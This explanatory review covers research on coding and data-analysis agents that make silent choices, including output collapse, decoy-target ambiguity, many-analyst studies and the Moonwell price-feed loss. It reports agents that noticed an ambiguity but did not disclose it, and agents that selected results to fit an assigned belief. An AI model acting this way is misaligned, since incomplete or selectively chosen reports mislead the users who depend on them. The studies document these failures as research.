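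An MBPP exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote a function that returns the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests expect the largest whole number. Given the list [3, 7.5, "apple"], the function would return 7.5 instead of the expected 3. Many readers would prefer the model's interpretation. Because its programs all interpret the exercise the same way, the check in ClarifyGPT would put them in a single group and would not ask a clarifying question.

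The procedure for detecting collapse is a shorter version of resampling. The model writes one program at a time, and each new program runs on the same inputs as the first. If one behaves differently from the first, the procedure stops and reports no collapse. If all k programs in the sampling budget behave alike, it reports a collapse.

This can be a mistake, since the next program might have been the one that differed. Richter and Papadakis therefore work out how large k has to be. Let ε be the probability that a new program behaves differently from those seen so far. The chance that k independent programs all fail to reveal this is (1 − ε)ᵏ. If δ is the largest chance of such a miss that the user will accept, the number of programs needed is

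k = log(δ) / log(1 − ε), rounded up to a whole number.

To rule out a 1% chance of different behaviour with 95% confidence, set ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005 ≈ 298.1, or 299 programs, which the paper rounds to 300. The same formula shows how little a smaller sample can rule out:

| Programs that all behave alike | Chance of different behaviour that remains possible at 95% confidence |
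|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 25 | Up to 11% |
| 300 | Up to 1% |

Most users will stay near the top of this table because of the cost. Richter and Papadakis estimate that sampling Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the study's 378 MBPP exercises costs about $13 for ten programs per exercise and over $391 for 300. Even 300 programs offer only a limited guarantee, because the formula covers only what the model is likely to write. If a model never writes the second reading, no amount of sampling will reveal it. The result also depends on whether the test inputs include a distinguishing input.

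### How often models collapse

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on deliberately flawed versions of three benchmarks. For MBPP, they used the versions that Larbi and colleagues had made by asking GPT-4 to rewrite each exercise as ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. HumanEval and LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, each had one underspecified version. The researchers normally generated ten programs per task and compared them on the benchmarks' own test inputs.

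The flawed requests made programs more varied on average. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measure of inconsistency was 2.79 times as high as on the original requests. But on many tasks, the programs didn't vary at all. All ten programs behaved alike on 50 to 73% of the flawed MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With 25 programs per task, the range was 24 to 62%.

In many of those cases, the programs agreed on a reading that failed the tests. Such detrimental collapse affected 23 to 55% of the flawed MBPP tasks, compared with 10 to 11% of the originals. (Elsewhere the paper gives 10 to 16% for the originals.) The results for GPT-4.1-mini show how the two kinds of collapse relate, and what happened when the researchers added clarifying questions:

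| Version of the tasks | All ten programs agree | All ten agree and fail | Pass rate before questions | Pass rate after questions | Pass rate on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 36.4% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 32.7% | 51.3% | 75.8% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 11.2% | 13.8% | 75.8% |
| HumanEval, underspecified | 76.2% | 11.0% | 71.4% | 82.9% | 84.1% |
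| LiveCodeBench, underspecified | 53.3% | 31.9% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 28.1% |

Agreement usually meant success on HumanEval and failure on the contradictory MBPP tasks, so it is a poor guide to whether the model has understood a request unless the user already knows something about the quality of the requests. Richter and Papadakis attribute the smaller losses on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench to the example inputs and outputs in those task descriptions, which partly make up for the missing details.

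Raising a model's temperature, which controls how much its choice of words varies between attempts, reduces collapse a little. For GPT-4.1-mini, an increase from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the rate of detrimental collapse from 15.1% to 10.3% on the original MBPP tasks and from 38.5% to 30.1% on LiveCodeBench. This requires no extra computation, but most of the collapse remained, and high temperatures often make the code worse.

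Larger samples have a stronger effect, though part of it comes from how the researchers count collapse. On the original MBPP tasks, the collapse rate fell from 24.1% with one program to 11.1% with ten and 8.5% with 25. A single program always agrees with itself, so the first figure is the share of tasks the model failed. With small samples, many ordinary failures count as collapse because the programs have had too little chance to differ.

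### What collapse does to a clarification dialogue

Asking the user is the obvious remedy for an ambiguous request, but a system based on resampling asks only when the sampled programs disagree. Richter and Papadakis simulated such dialogues with GPT-4.1-mini. A second language model, which had access to the intended program, played the user. If the sampled programs fell into more than one group, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question, the simulated user answered, and GPT-4.1-mini generated new programs from the updated request. The dialogue ended once all the programs agreed.

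As the table shows, the first question alone raised the pass rate on the ambiguous MBPP tasks from 36.4% to 46.8%, and further questions raised it to 51.3%, still 24.5 points below the rate on the original tasks. One reason for this gap is collapse. In 23% of the ambiguous tasks, all the programs agreed on a failing answer from the start, so the simulated user never had a chance to correct them.

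Questions can also address the wrong point, because the model bases them on differences between its own programs. Suppose the dates are written day first but every program reads them month first, while some programs skip blank rows and others stop with an error. The model will ask about blank rows. Once the user answers, the programs will agree, but they will all still misread the dates.

The paper also reports that detrimental collapse increased during the dialogues. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, it rose from 23.0% before any question to 37.3% after one and 48.7% at the end. This increase mostly follows from the design, not from harm done by the questions. A dialogue ends only when all the programs agree, so every task that still fails at that point counts as a detrimental collapse. The final 48.7% is therefore every task outside the 51.3% that passed. More tasks ended with correct code than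 before, but the remaining failures no longer come with any disagreement that could warn the user.

### Limits of the collapse figures

Collapse is "detrimental" when the programs fail the benchmark's tests, which can happen for reasons unrelated to the choice of reading. Such failures are the biggest concern on LiveCodeBench, where the tasks are hard. GPT-4.1-mini passed only 28% of the original problems, and its programs agreed on a failing answer in 32% of them. Leaving out details hardly changed the rate of detrimental collapse there, which was between 0.92 and 1.00 times the original rate across the three models. If misread requests were the main cause, the rate should have risen. The LiveCodeBench figure is therefore better evidence that models repeat the same mistakes on hard problems than that they silently settle on one reading.

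MBPP has easier tasks, and the rate did rise there with every type of flaw. The flaws were artificial, though. To make an exercise on the volume of a triangular prism ambiguous, GPT-4 described a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". The model given this description calculated only the area of a triangle. Five researchers reviewed the rewritten tasks and judged 85% of them natural. Larbi and colleagues edited the rejected ones until the reviewers accepted them all, but few people would describe a prism this way.

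The contradictory tasks are even harder. Their descriptions contain conflicting requirements, while the hidden tests still enforce the original ones. No program can satisfy such a description in full, and a programmer without access to the tests would often fail too. GPT-4.1-mini has its highest rate of detrimental collapse on these tasks, at 49.7%, so the top of the 23 to 55% range is a poor guide to everyday requests. The ambiguous and incomplete versions are closer to what a user might write.

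Some of the published numbers also need checking. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B have pass rates within 0.1 points of each other on the incomplete and contradictory MBPP tasks at all four sample sizes, but their results clearly differ on the ambiguous tasks and the other benchmarks. A copying error in the table seems more likely than a coincidence. The main finding does not depend on those entries, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 also collapsed on 60 to 66% of the flawed MBPP tasks.

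Test inputs are another possible source of error, because the benchmarks supply them, whereas a real user would have to generate them. Richter and Papadakis repeated the comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1,000 generated inputs per task. Detrimental collapse became 1.03 to 1.14 times as common on most of the flawed benchmarks, which suggests that the generated inputs distinguished programs less well. On LiveCodeBench, its rate fell by about half.

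The experiments show that programs often agree, but not why. A provider could create artificial agreement by storing and reusing earlier replies. To guard against this, the researchers spread their requests over separate sessions and access keys, and they also found collapse in the openly available Qwen3. A model might also have memorised the exercises during training. Collapse also occurred on LiveCodeBench problems published after January 2025, which suggests that memorisation isn't the whole explanation, though the difficulty of those problems weakens this evidence.

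Richter and Papadakis leave the causes to future research. They compared only finished programs, so they can't distinguish a model that never considered a second reading from one that considered it and rejected it. The difference matters for any remedy, because only a model that considered both readings could report the choice if asked, for example as a "decision pin", a short record kept with the code.

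None of the three models is among the strongest available now, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Haing and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, but their experiment was smaller and left out programs that failed the visible tests. Liu and colleagues' October 2026 results cover more recent models, but they measure missed requirements, not whether repeated attempts agree. GPT-5.6-Sol met all the requirements in 64.1% of tasks when given the full specification, and in 10.9% at the first attempt when given the partial one. More capable models still struggled with incomplete requests, but they may differ in how often they give the same wrong answer twice.

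## Silent choices in data analysis

Richter and Papadakis found that models often write the same program repeatedly for a short exercise. Repeated analyses of a dataset can vary much more, because an analysis involves many more decisions. These include what to predict, how to score the predictions, which rows to leave out and how strong the evidence must be before a result counts. Ten such decisions with two options each allow 1,024 different analyses. Testing the code also helps less than usual, because nobody knows the right answer before running the analysis.

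### A dataset with two possible targets

In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested what coding agents do when a prediction task leaves out something basic. They took tasks from two public benchmarks in the style of Kaggle data science competitions and paired each with an ambiguous version. The ambiguity concerns the target (the quantity to predict) in 51 pairs and the metric (the formula that scores the predictions) in the other 61.

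One of the clear tasks is to predict the number of bicycles rented per hour, which the data file lists in a column named `count`. The ambiguous version renames that column `val_1`, adds a second column named `val_2`, and gives the agent only the instruction to "predict value". It also renames the weather and calendar columns `f_01`, `f_02` and so on.

The added column is a decoy, designed to look as plausible as the real target. The researchers built it in four steps:

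1. They selected columns that are only weakly related to the true target.
2. They put these columns on a common scale and added them up, which gave each row a score.
3. They sorted the rows by score and dealt out the true target's own values in that order, the smallest value to the lowest-scoring row.
4. They added noise until a standard prediction model could learn the decoy about as well as the true target.

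For example, three rows might have true values of 10, 30 and 20, and scores of 0.2, 1.5 and −0.7. Their decoy values before the noise would be 20, 30 and 10. These are the same numbers in a different order, so comparing the two columns' averages or ranges doesn't show which is the true target. The column name doesn't show it either, since the true target is `val_1` in 31 tasks and `val_2` in 20.

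The fourth step didn't work in seven tasks, where the two columns still differed by more than 0.10 in how well the model could predict them. The researchers also tested six ways of picking out the true target, including asking language models. These methods were right 49 to 63% of the time. None was clearly better than guessing, though 51 tasks are too few to rule out a small advantage.

### Wrong half the time, and almost never flagged

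Stoisser and colleagues gave the tasks to agents running on five models. The agents had nobody to ask, but they could have mentioned the problem in their final answers. The last two columns come from a separate audit in which a language model classified those answers.

| Model | Right target | Wrong target | No valid result | Answer names the target without inviting correction | Answer invites correction |
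|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 43% | 14% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 47% | 6% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 59% | 16% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 39% | 6% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 63% | 10% | 65% | 4% |

The agents' error rates of 39 to 63% don't show that they guessed badly, because anyone who picks one of two equally plausible columns at random will be wrong about half the time. An agent that always chose `val_1` would be wrong on 39% of the tasks, and one that always chose `val_2` would be wrong on 61%. The problem is that the agents didn't tell the user they were guessing.

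The paper states that the agents flagged the ambiguity in none of the tasks. In the audit, however, GPT-5.4 invited correction in 4% of its answers. Many other answers named the column the agent had predicted, which could alert a user who knows that the other column is the right one, but a user who doesn't know the file well would have no reason to suspect there had been a choice.

The collapse experiments left open whether agents miss an ambiguity or notice it without telling the user. The audit helps answer this because it also covered the agents' reasoning and code. Gemini 3 Flash explicitly noted the missing target in 64% of its runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 42% and GPT-5.4 in 30%. These agents often saw the ambiguity and still didn't raise it with the user. The two other models almost never acknowledged it explicitly, so they may not have noticed it.

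Some agents interpreted the data in ways the researchers hadn't planned. In the bicycle task, Gemini 3 Flash treated the two columns as casual and registered riders, which add up to total rentals in the original dataset, so it trained its model on `val_1 + val_2`. The program ran and produced a valid file of predictions, but the score fell from 0.937 on the clear version to 0.692.

Average scores across all the target tasks fell by 0.10 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. When agents chose the right target, they averaged 0.70 to 0.85, well above their averages of 0.49 to 0.64 on the clear versions of all the tasks, which is hard to explain if they were only guessing. Stoisser and colleagues suggest that agents made most of their right choices on tasks that were easier to disambiguate. If so, some of the tasks were less ambiguous than intended.

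### A missing scoring rule

The metric can affect what the agent should submit, even when the target is clear. In one task, the agent predicts which requests for a free pizza succeeded. The metric is the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well the predictions rank successful requests above unsuccessful ones, so the agent should submit probabilities such as 0.8 and 0.6. If the metric were accuracy, a yes or no for each request would be enough. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without the metric, submitted only zeros and ones, so all the requests it marked "yes" were tied in the ranking. It scored 0.340, compared with 0.589 on the clear version.

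Agents optimised for the wrong metric in 5 to 18% of the ambiguous tasks. Stoisser and colleagues report a silent failure rate of 16 to 62%, which also includes cases where an agent made no real attempt, such as submitting the same value for every row. That rate probably overstates the effect of ambiguity, because for four of the five models these non-attempts were about as common after the agent had been allowed to ask about the metric. Most of them therefore seem to have another cause.

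The agents also disclosed their assumptions about the metric less often than those about the target. They never invited correction in their final answers, and between 82 and 100% of these answers mentioned no assumption. The agents rarely mentioned one in their reasoning either. Data scientists often use a conventional metric when none is specified, and the agents may have considered this too routine to report.

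### What one question recovers

In another condition, the agent could inspect the data and then ask one question of up to 50 words before modelling. Claude Haiku 4.6, which had the missing information, answered truthfully but only on the exact point raised. When agents could ask a question, the rate of wrong targets fell from 39–63% to 2–24%. The agents regained roughly 60 to 89% of the score they had lost on the target tasks, and at least three quarters on the metric tasks, where the losses were small.

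These figures show the value of a colleague who always knows the answer and is always available. A real client may not know which column is right, or may not answer until next week. On the other hand, a real conversation can go beyond one question.

The agents had more trouble deciding when to ask. Stoisser and colleagues compared an instruction that allowed the agent to ask a question with a stricter one. The stricter instruction told the agent to ask only if it couldn't settle the matter from the instructions and data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions. Each cell below gives the percentage of ambiguous tasks on which the agent asked, followed by the percentage of clear tasks on which it asked, so a perfect result would be 100 / 0.

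| Model | Target, question allowed | Target, strict | Metric, question allowed | Metric, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 88 | 96 / 2 | 95 / 95 | 16 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 98 | 51 / 8 | 79 / 87 | 0 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 100 | 67 / 2 | 100 / 100 | 5 / 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 51 | 94 / 0 | 100 / 33 | 70 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 65 | 33 / 4 | 100 / 87 | 0 / 0 |

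When asking carried no penalty, most agents asked a question whether they needed to or not. Many of the unnecessary questions were about style preferences or were requests for modelling advice. Under the strict instruction, both Gemini models handled the target tasks almost perfectly, so the skill is achievable. Under the same instruction, four of the five models asked almost no questions on the metric tasks. Two unexplained columns in a file are easy to notice, but nothing in the data points to a missing metric.

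Ambig-DS can't show how often such ambiguity occurs in practice, because few real files have a deliberately matched decoy and columns called `f_01`. There are also now stronger models than the five in the study. Still, the study is good evidence that an agent can produce a valid file of predictions without solving the intended problem.

### Thousands of analyses of the same data

A request remains ambiguous even when it specifies the quantity to estimate. In a 2018 experiment, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise with AI agents.

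The three datasets were the football data, data from a trial of whether AI tools slow programmers down, and a long-running American election survey. Each agent was given a hypothesis and the exact quantity to report, but on its own it cleaned the data, chose the statistical model and drew the conclusion. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3.

The researchers also gave each agent one of five personas. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one believed it. The researchers told the other two to search for supporting results, and told the more extreme one that its main objective was to maximise the evidence.

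An automated reviewer then read the record of every run and rejected those with invented results, the wrong quantity or no proper measure of uncertainty. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs (67%). The failure rate was 21 to 23% for the neutral, doubting and believing personas, and 53 to 57% for the two that searched for support. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and 26 to 48% of the other models' runs, so it may have been biased towards its own.

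The approved runs still disagreed. On the election survey, some found that watching more television news goes with a larger gap between people's declared ideology and their views on policy, while others found a smaller gap. The agents had used different numbers of control variables, different types of regression and different ways of combining survey years, none of which is a mistake in itself.

The persona had a large effect on the conclusion. Runs with the most extreme supporting persona declared the hypothesis supported more often than runs with the doubting persona, by 34 percentage points on the election survey and 66 on the programming trial. Rejecting flawed runs narrowed this gap but did not close it. Personas that simply believed or doubted the hypothesis made only a modest difference. On the football and programming data, different language models with the same persona could also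 reach quite different rates of support.

### Different methods, similar estimates

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) reports a seemingly more reassuring result. Its title calls the agents "methodologically diverse, empirically consistent, interpretively vulnerable". The researchers ran Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 twenty times each on a question that 73 human teams had already studied, whether immigration reduces public support for social policy.

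The agents varied their methods. Claude Code produced 53 estimates per run on average, and Codex produced 18. Yet the estimates mostly fell in the same range as those from a sample of 20 human teams, and most couldn't be distinguished from zero. Only 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs and 3 of the 20 Codex runs concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

"Consistent" here means consistent with the human teams, whose estimates ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. About 23% of Codex's estimates were significantly negative and 16% significantly positive. Both studies therefore show that different runs can produce conflicting estimates. They differ in emphasis because Bertran and colleagues took one main estimate from each run, while Alizadeh and colleagues compared whole distributions of estimates with a human benchmark. The questions and models also differ, and when an effect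 is near zero, most runs can easily reach the same conclusion of "not supported".

Both studies found that an instruction to look for support can change the conclusion. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code's verdicts in favour rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, with the share that were significantly negative rising from 19% to 26%. In Bertran and colleagues' experiment, the supporting personas also shifted the reported statistics on two of the three datasets, perhaps because they were told to search exhaustively.

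Claude Code's change of verdict depended partly on a silent choice. A run with dozens of estimates needs a rule for what counts as support, such as "at least four of the six outcomes must be negative and significant". Of the 20 runs told to find support, 12 set no such rule in their plans, and at least 10 of those 12 declared the hypothesis supported. Under neutral instructions, nine runs set no rule, and two of them found support. A reader who saw only the verdict wouldn't know that the plan had no rule for reaching it.

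### Choices made while preparing the data

Alizadeh and colleagues also had the agents reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier paper on the same question. Given only a description of the methods, the agents matched the direction and significance of 69 to 78% of the figures, but almost never the exact numbers. With the original code, they matched all of them, apart from one misprint in the paper.

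Much of the difference came from four decisions about data preparation that the paper and its supplement had left out. One concerned household income in the 1996 survey, where the value 999,996 stands for "no answer". A program that treats this value as an income makes the people who declined to answer the richest in the sample. If ten people earn 30,000 and one gives no answer, the average income comes out at about 118,000. A program that treats the value as missing still has to drop the person or fill in a plausible income. The other three decisions covered self-employment, education levels and the choice of a comparison country. Together, such choices changed the sample size by up to about 1,000 respondents.

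Here the original human researchers had made the silent choices. The agents filled the same gaps differently from run to run because the paper contained no information to guide them.

### What a stated belief can do

Alizadeh and colleagues also told some agents that they believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimate hardly changed, and the number of supporting verdicts rose only from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex, which could be chance. Miao, Pritchard and Zou found a much stronger effect in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026).

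They gave agents opposing beliefs about four questions, including the one on immigration, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. In each of ten rounds, every agent fitted ten statistical models and looked at the results. After the last round, it picked one of the 100 models as its answer. On immigration, the average difference between the two camps was 0.020, or 72% of the 0.028 difference between human researchers with opposing views. A gap remained when the immigration figures were shuffled to remove any real relationship.

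The logs show that both camps got nearly identical results in the first round. One agent with anti-immigration views took an early negative result as evidence, while an agent with the opposite views attributed a similar result to differences between countries and added controls for them. The camps' results diverged over the ten rounds, and each agent then tended to pick a final model that suited its belief.

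This probably explains why the studies disagree. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged everything an agent ran, so their estimates leave out the final selection. Their agents also didn't have to react to results over ten rounds. And they compared a believer with a neutral agent, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two believers on opposite sides, which should roughly double any gap. Bertran and colleagues, who found only a modest effect of belief, didn't require a long search either. A belief probably matters most when an agent tries many models and reports one.

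Silent choices were hard to detect in the finished reports. A separate AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses in the study, or 86%. Human experts read summaries of 40 of them, and a majority of the experts found no major error in 31. The experts often disagreed with one another, so this doesn't establish that the analyses were sound. Still, someone who checks whether the reported model is reasonable can't tell if the agent tried 99 others.

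### Choices that a checklist misses

If reviewers asked agents to fill in a standard list of decisions, the list would cover only those its author thought of. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) examined 204 of Bertran and colleagues' football analyses, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5, along with 19 by human teams. Bertran and colleagues had sorted the agents' choices into 21 fixed categories, and 33% of 1,120 recorded items fit none of them.

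ForkSCOPE works from the code instead. A language model marks every passage that makes a decision, looks for a matching statement in the written report, and groups decisions that answer the same question. A person reviews the doubtful groupings. The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, about 18 each, which answered 317 different questions. Most questions came up in only a few analyses, which helps explain why a short list misses so much.

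Between 7 and 9% of the decisions, or one or two per analysis, appeared in the code but not in the report. The agents had been told to document every methodological choice, so the share may be higher in everyday use. Reports can also be too vague to help. Someone working from the text alone would recover about 64% of the agents' decisions and 53% of the human teams'.

Only 17 of the 317 questions were both common and contested. The one most closely linked to the verdict was how the analysis calculated its standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of an estimate. This choice can make the same estimate "significant" or "not significant", and few readers would think to ask about it. Miao and colleagues saw something similar on immigration. The gap between agents with opposing beliefs was smaller than the human teams' gap in effect size, but about nine times as large in statistical strength.

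### Running every reasonable version

An analyst can address silent choices by reporting several results side by side, whereas a program in daily use has to follow one reading. The analyst lists the open decisions and the defensible options for each, runs all the combinations and reports the spread. Statisticians call this a multiverse analysis, or a specification curve when they plot the estimates in order of size and mark the choices behind each one below it.

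In a made-up example, a shop wants to know whether a new checkout page leads to larger orders. The order values recorded for the old page are 20, 22, 24 and a blank, and those for the new page are 19, 21, 23 and 97. The blank could be an abandoned order or a lost record, and the 97 could be a bulk purchase or a typing error. The shop also hasn't said whether to compare means or medians.

| Blank | Order of 97 | New minus old, mean | New minus old, median |
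|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | Kept | +18 | 0 |
| Left out | Left out | −1 | −1 |
| Counted as zero | Kept | +23.5 | +1 |
| Counted as zero | Left out | +4.5 | 0 |

An agent that reported only "+18" would have made three silent choices. The full table shows that the large gains depend on using the mean and trusting a single order, so the shop knows to look up that order first.

Agents can run many analyses cheaply. Miao and colleagues estimate that one of their analyses costs about $1.68 and takes about 15 minutes. They also propose an "m-value", which is the probability that a reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the table, two of the eight results are +18 or more, so with equal weights the m-value of "+18" is 0.25. They estimate the m-value for real studies by having agents carry out many analyses and log each one. In the human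 immigration study, this method put 13.5% of the reported analyses in the most extreme 5%.

Bertran and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of results for any analysis an agent produces and publishing the exact prompts. They also show that specifying choices in writing can narrow this spread. When agents received one human team's documented method for the football data, their estimates clustered around that team's result, even though the agents still had to settle some details themselves.

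A careless analysis widens the spread of results for no good reason, and a third of Bertran and colleagues' runs failed their check. If 80% of agents find an effect, that may reflect which method the models tend to use rather than a fact about the world. Comparing runs also shares the main weakness of resampling, because if every run misreads the dates in the same way, the curve will look flat and won't reveal the error.

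## How a hidden choice becomes a fact that other systems rely on

The result of a data analysis usually goes to a person, who can still ask where a number came from, but a program in daily use often passes its output straight to another program, with no one there to question it. The more programs the output passes through, the harder it becomes to discover that there was a choice, and to change it.

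### How a choice hardens

In the earlier example, a parcel seemed to take 61 days instead of two because a program read day-first dates month first. Suppose the parcel came from a shop that ships all its orders in the first week of each month and delivers them within five days. No day in the file is then above twelve, so the program runs without an error and turns every day of delivery time into roughly a month.

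| Stage | What happens in the shop | Information lost | Cost of a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code runs, and someone merges it (adds it to the shared code) | The program finishes and the numbers look like numbers | That the agent had a choice, and why it chose month first | One line |
| The program stores its output | The value 61 goes into a database column called `delivery_days` | The two dates and their format | The line, plus recalculating every row from the original files, if the shop still has them |
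| Other programs read the output | One of them emails a voucher to anyone whose parcel took more than 14 days | That the number came from dates at all | Also a search for every program and report that uses the column. The shop can't take back the vouchers |
| Later code adapts to the output | Every customer gets a voucher, so a developer asks an agent to send fewer. It raises the limit to 75 days | The symptom that might have led someone to the mistake | Also finding code that works only with the wrong numbers |
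| Someone corrects the date format | New parcels take two or three days, and the vouchers stop | Which rows in the column are right | The format, the limit and the old rows all have to change together |

The new limit of 75 days causes the most trouble. A parcel that took two days appears as 59 to 62 days, and one that took three appears as 89 to 92. The limit separates the two groups, so the vouchers go to the customers who waited longest. The agent that chose it looked at the data and did what the developer asked. But the voucher program now works only as long as the dates are wrong. A test with 61 as its expected result would cause a similar problem, because it would fail as soon as someone fixed the format.

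After the correction, a developer who sees that the vouchers have stopped will probably suspect the most recent change and may well undo it.

### A price in the wrong unit

In February 2026, a number in the wrong unit passed review and went live in Moonwell, a lending service made up of programs on several blockchains. Users deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow another. The programs compare the dollar values of the two, using prices from a price feed. If the collateral is worth too little compared with the loan, anyone may repay part of the loan and take collateral in return. This is called liquidation, and automated traders, or bots, constantly look for chances to do it.

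One of the cryptocurrencies is cbETH, a token from the exchange Coinbase. It represents ether (ETH) that earns rewards, and because the rewards add up over time, one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH. Calculating its price in dollars takes one multiplication:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × about 1,960 dollars per ETH ≈ 2,200 dollars per cbETH

According to Moonwell's post-mortem, quoted in Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, the new feed used only the first number. It reported a price of about $1.12 when the market value was roughly $2,200. The ether price given above, about $1,960, is the market value divided by the reported price. The calculation left out the ether price, so the reported price was too low by that factor.

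Nothing about 1.12 shows that it is a ratio. Many cryptocurrencies trade at about a dollar, so a program that expects a price in dollars can accept 1.12 as one. Like the 61 in the shop's database, the number came without the information needed to check it.

A core contributor submitted the change as part of a routine upgrade, pull request 578, which switched Moonwell's remaining markets on two blockchains to new "wrapper" programs around their price feeds. The wrappers were meant to give Moonwell a share of the profit that traders make from price updates. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an anonymous but detailed account, describes how the change passed every check. GitHub Copilot reviewed the four changed files and left four comments. Human reviewers approved the code, and so did 99.1% of the votes cast by token holders, who decide on changes to Moonwell. The code checked that the price was above zero,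 and 1.12 passed that check.

### Four minutes to notice, five days to correct

The upgrade took effect at 18:01 UTC on 15 February, and according to Rekt, liquidations began in the same block, the batch of transactions that a blockchain processes together. A made-up borrower with 10 cbETH and a loan of $10,000 shows what a liquidation did at the wrong price:

| | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade | After the liquidation |
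|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral | 10 cbETH | 10 cbETH | None |
| Value according to the feed | $22,000 | $11.20 | $0 |
| Market value | $22,000 | $22,000 | $0 |
| Debt | $10,000 | $10,000 | $9,988.80 |

The liquidator pays $11.20 for tokens worth $22,000. (The table leaves out the small bonus that liquidators usually get.) The borrower loses the tokens but keeps the $10,000 loan, for a net loss of about $12,000. With the collateral gone, the borrower has no reason to repay the other $9,988.80, and Moonwell is left with a bad debt.

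Liquidators took about 1,096 cbETH in all. The tokens were worth about $2.4 million at the market price but would have cost the liquidators around $1,230 at the feed's price.

The wrong price also let people borrow cbETH with very little collateral. If Moonwell lends up to 80% of the value of a deposit, someone who deposits $100 can borrow $80 worth of cbETH. At $1.12 each, that is about 71 tokens. Their market value is about $157,000, so the borrower has little reason to repay the loan to recover a $100 deposit.

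Rekt puts the total bad debt at $1,779,045 and breaks it down by the asset borrowers owed. About $1.03 million, or 58%, was in cbETH. People who deposit cbETH as collateral normally borrow something else, so most of that share probably came from the cheap loans. If so, the liquidations account for less than half of the bad debt, although most reports focus on them.

Anthias Labs, the firm that manages risk for Moonwell, noticed the wrong price within four minutes and cut the limit on cbETH borrowing to 0.01. That blocked new loans but not liquidations, because the feed still reported $1.12. Correcting the feed required another vote and a waiting period, which together took five days and, according to the post-mortem, "could not be bypassed". Such a delay gives users time to notice a harmful change before it takes effect, but here it held up the fix for one already in place.

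The code needed only one more multiplication, but Moonwell also proposed to repay borrowers. According to a summary by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the proposal identified about 181 borrowers with net losses totalling about $2.68 million. Moonwell would pay them roughly $310,000 at once and the other $2.37 million over 12 months, from future fees and expected revenue from the new wrappers. The plan needed approval from token holders (The Cryptonomist, 2026). The $2.68 million is more than the $2.4 million that the seized tokens were worth at $2,200 each, so Moonwell must have used a higher price or included other losses.

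### Who left out the multiplication

The case became famous because the code's change history lists Claude Opus 4.6 as a co-author. Pashov, an auditor of blockchain programs, drew attention to it in a post that began "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code", quoted by ForkLog. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* reports that he later softened his criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same mistake and faulting the project for not testing rigorously enough.

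A co-author line shows that a model worked on a change, but not which lines it wrote. Rekt lists what Claude contributed: a fix to the validation of a number type, code for the case where two configurations share a feed, the removal of an unused import, and the check that a price is above zero. The list does not include the choice of feed for cbETH, so Rekt's evidence does not establish its conclusion that the AI made the error.

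OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", describes the model as co-author of the faulty code and leaves out Pashov's later view. Someone counting incidents in the database would have no reason to question this one, so the claim about who was responsible has come to be treated as fact, much as the price was.

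None of these accounts quotes the instructions the model received, so it is unclear whether the request left the choice of feed open. Even if it did, the mistake looks more like an ordinary bug than a silent assumption, because a system that counts in dollars needs a dollar price, and no reasonable reading of any request would value cbETH at $1.12. The case is good evidence of what happens after a wrong number enters a system, but weak evidence that a model's guess put it there.

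One developer, Mikko Ohtamaa, later gave the pull request to Claude and asked which feed address was wrong and why. His wording suggests that the mistake was a single address in a configuration, in which case there was no formula for reviewers to check. Rekt reports the question but not Claude's answer. Even a correct answer would be little evidence that Claude would have raised the problem unprompted, because Ohtamaa had already told it that an address was wrong.

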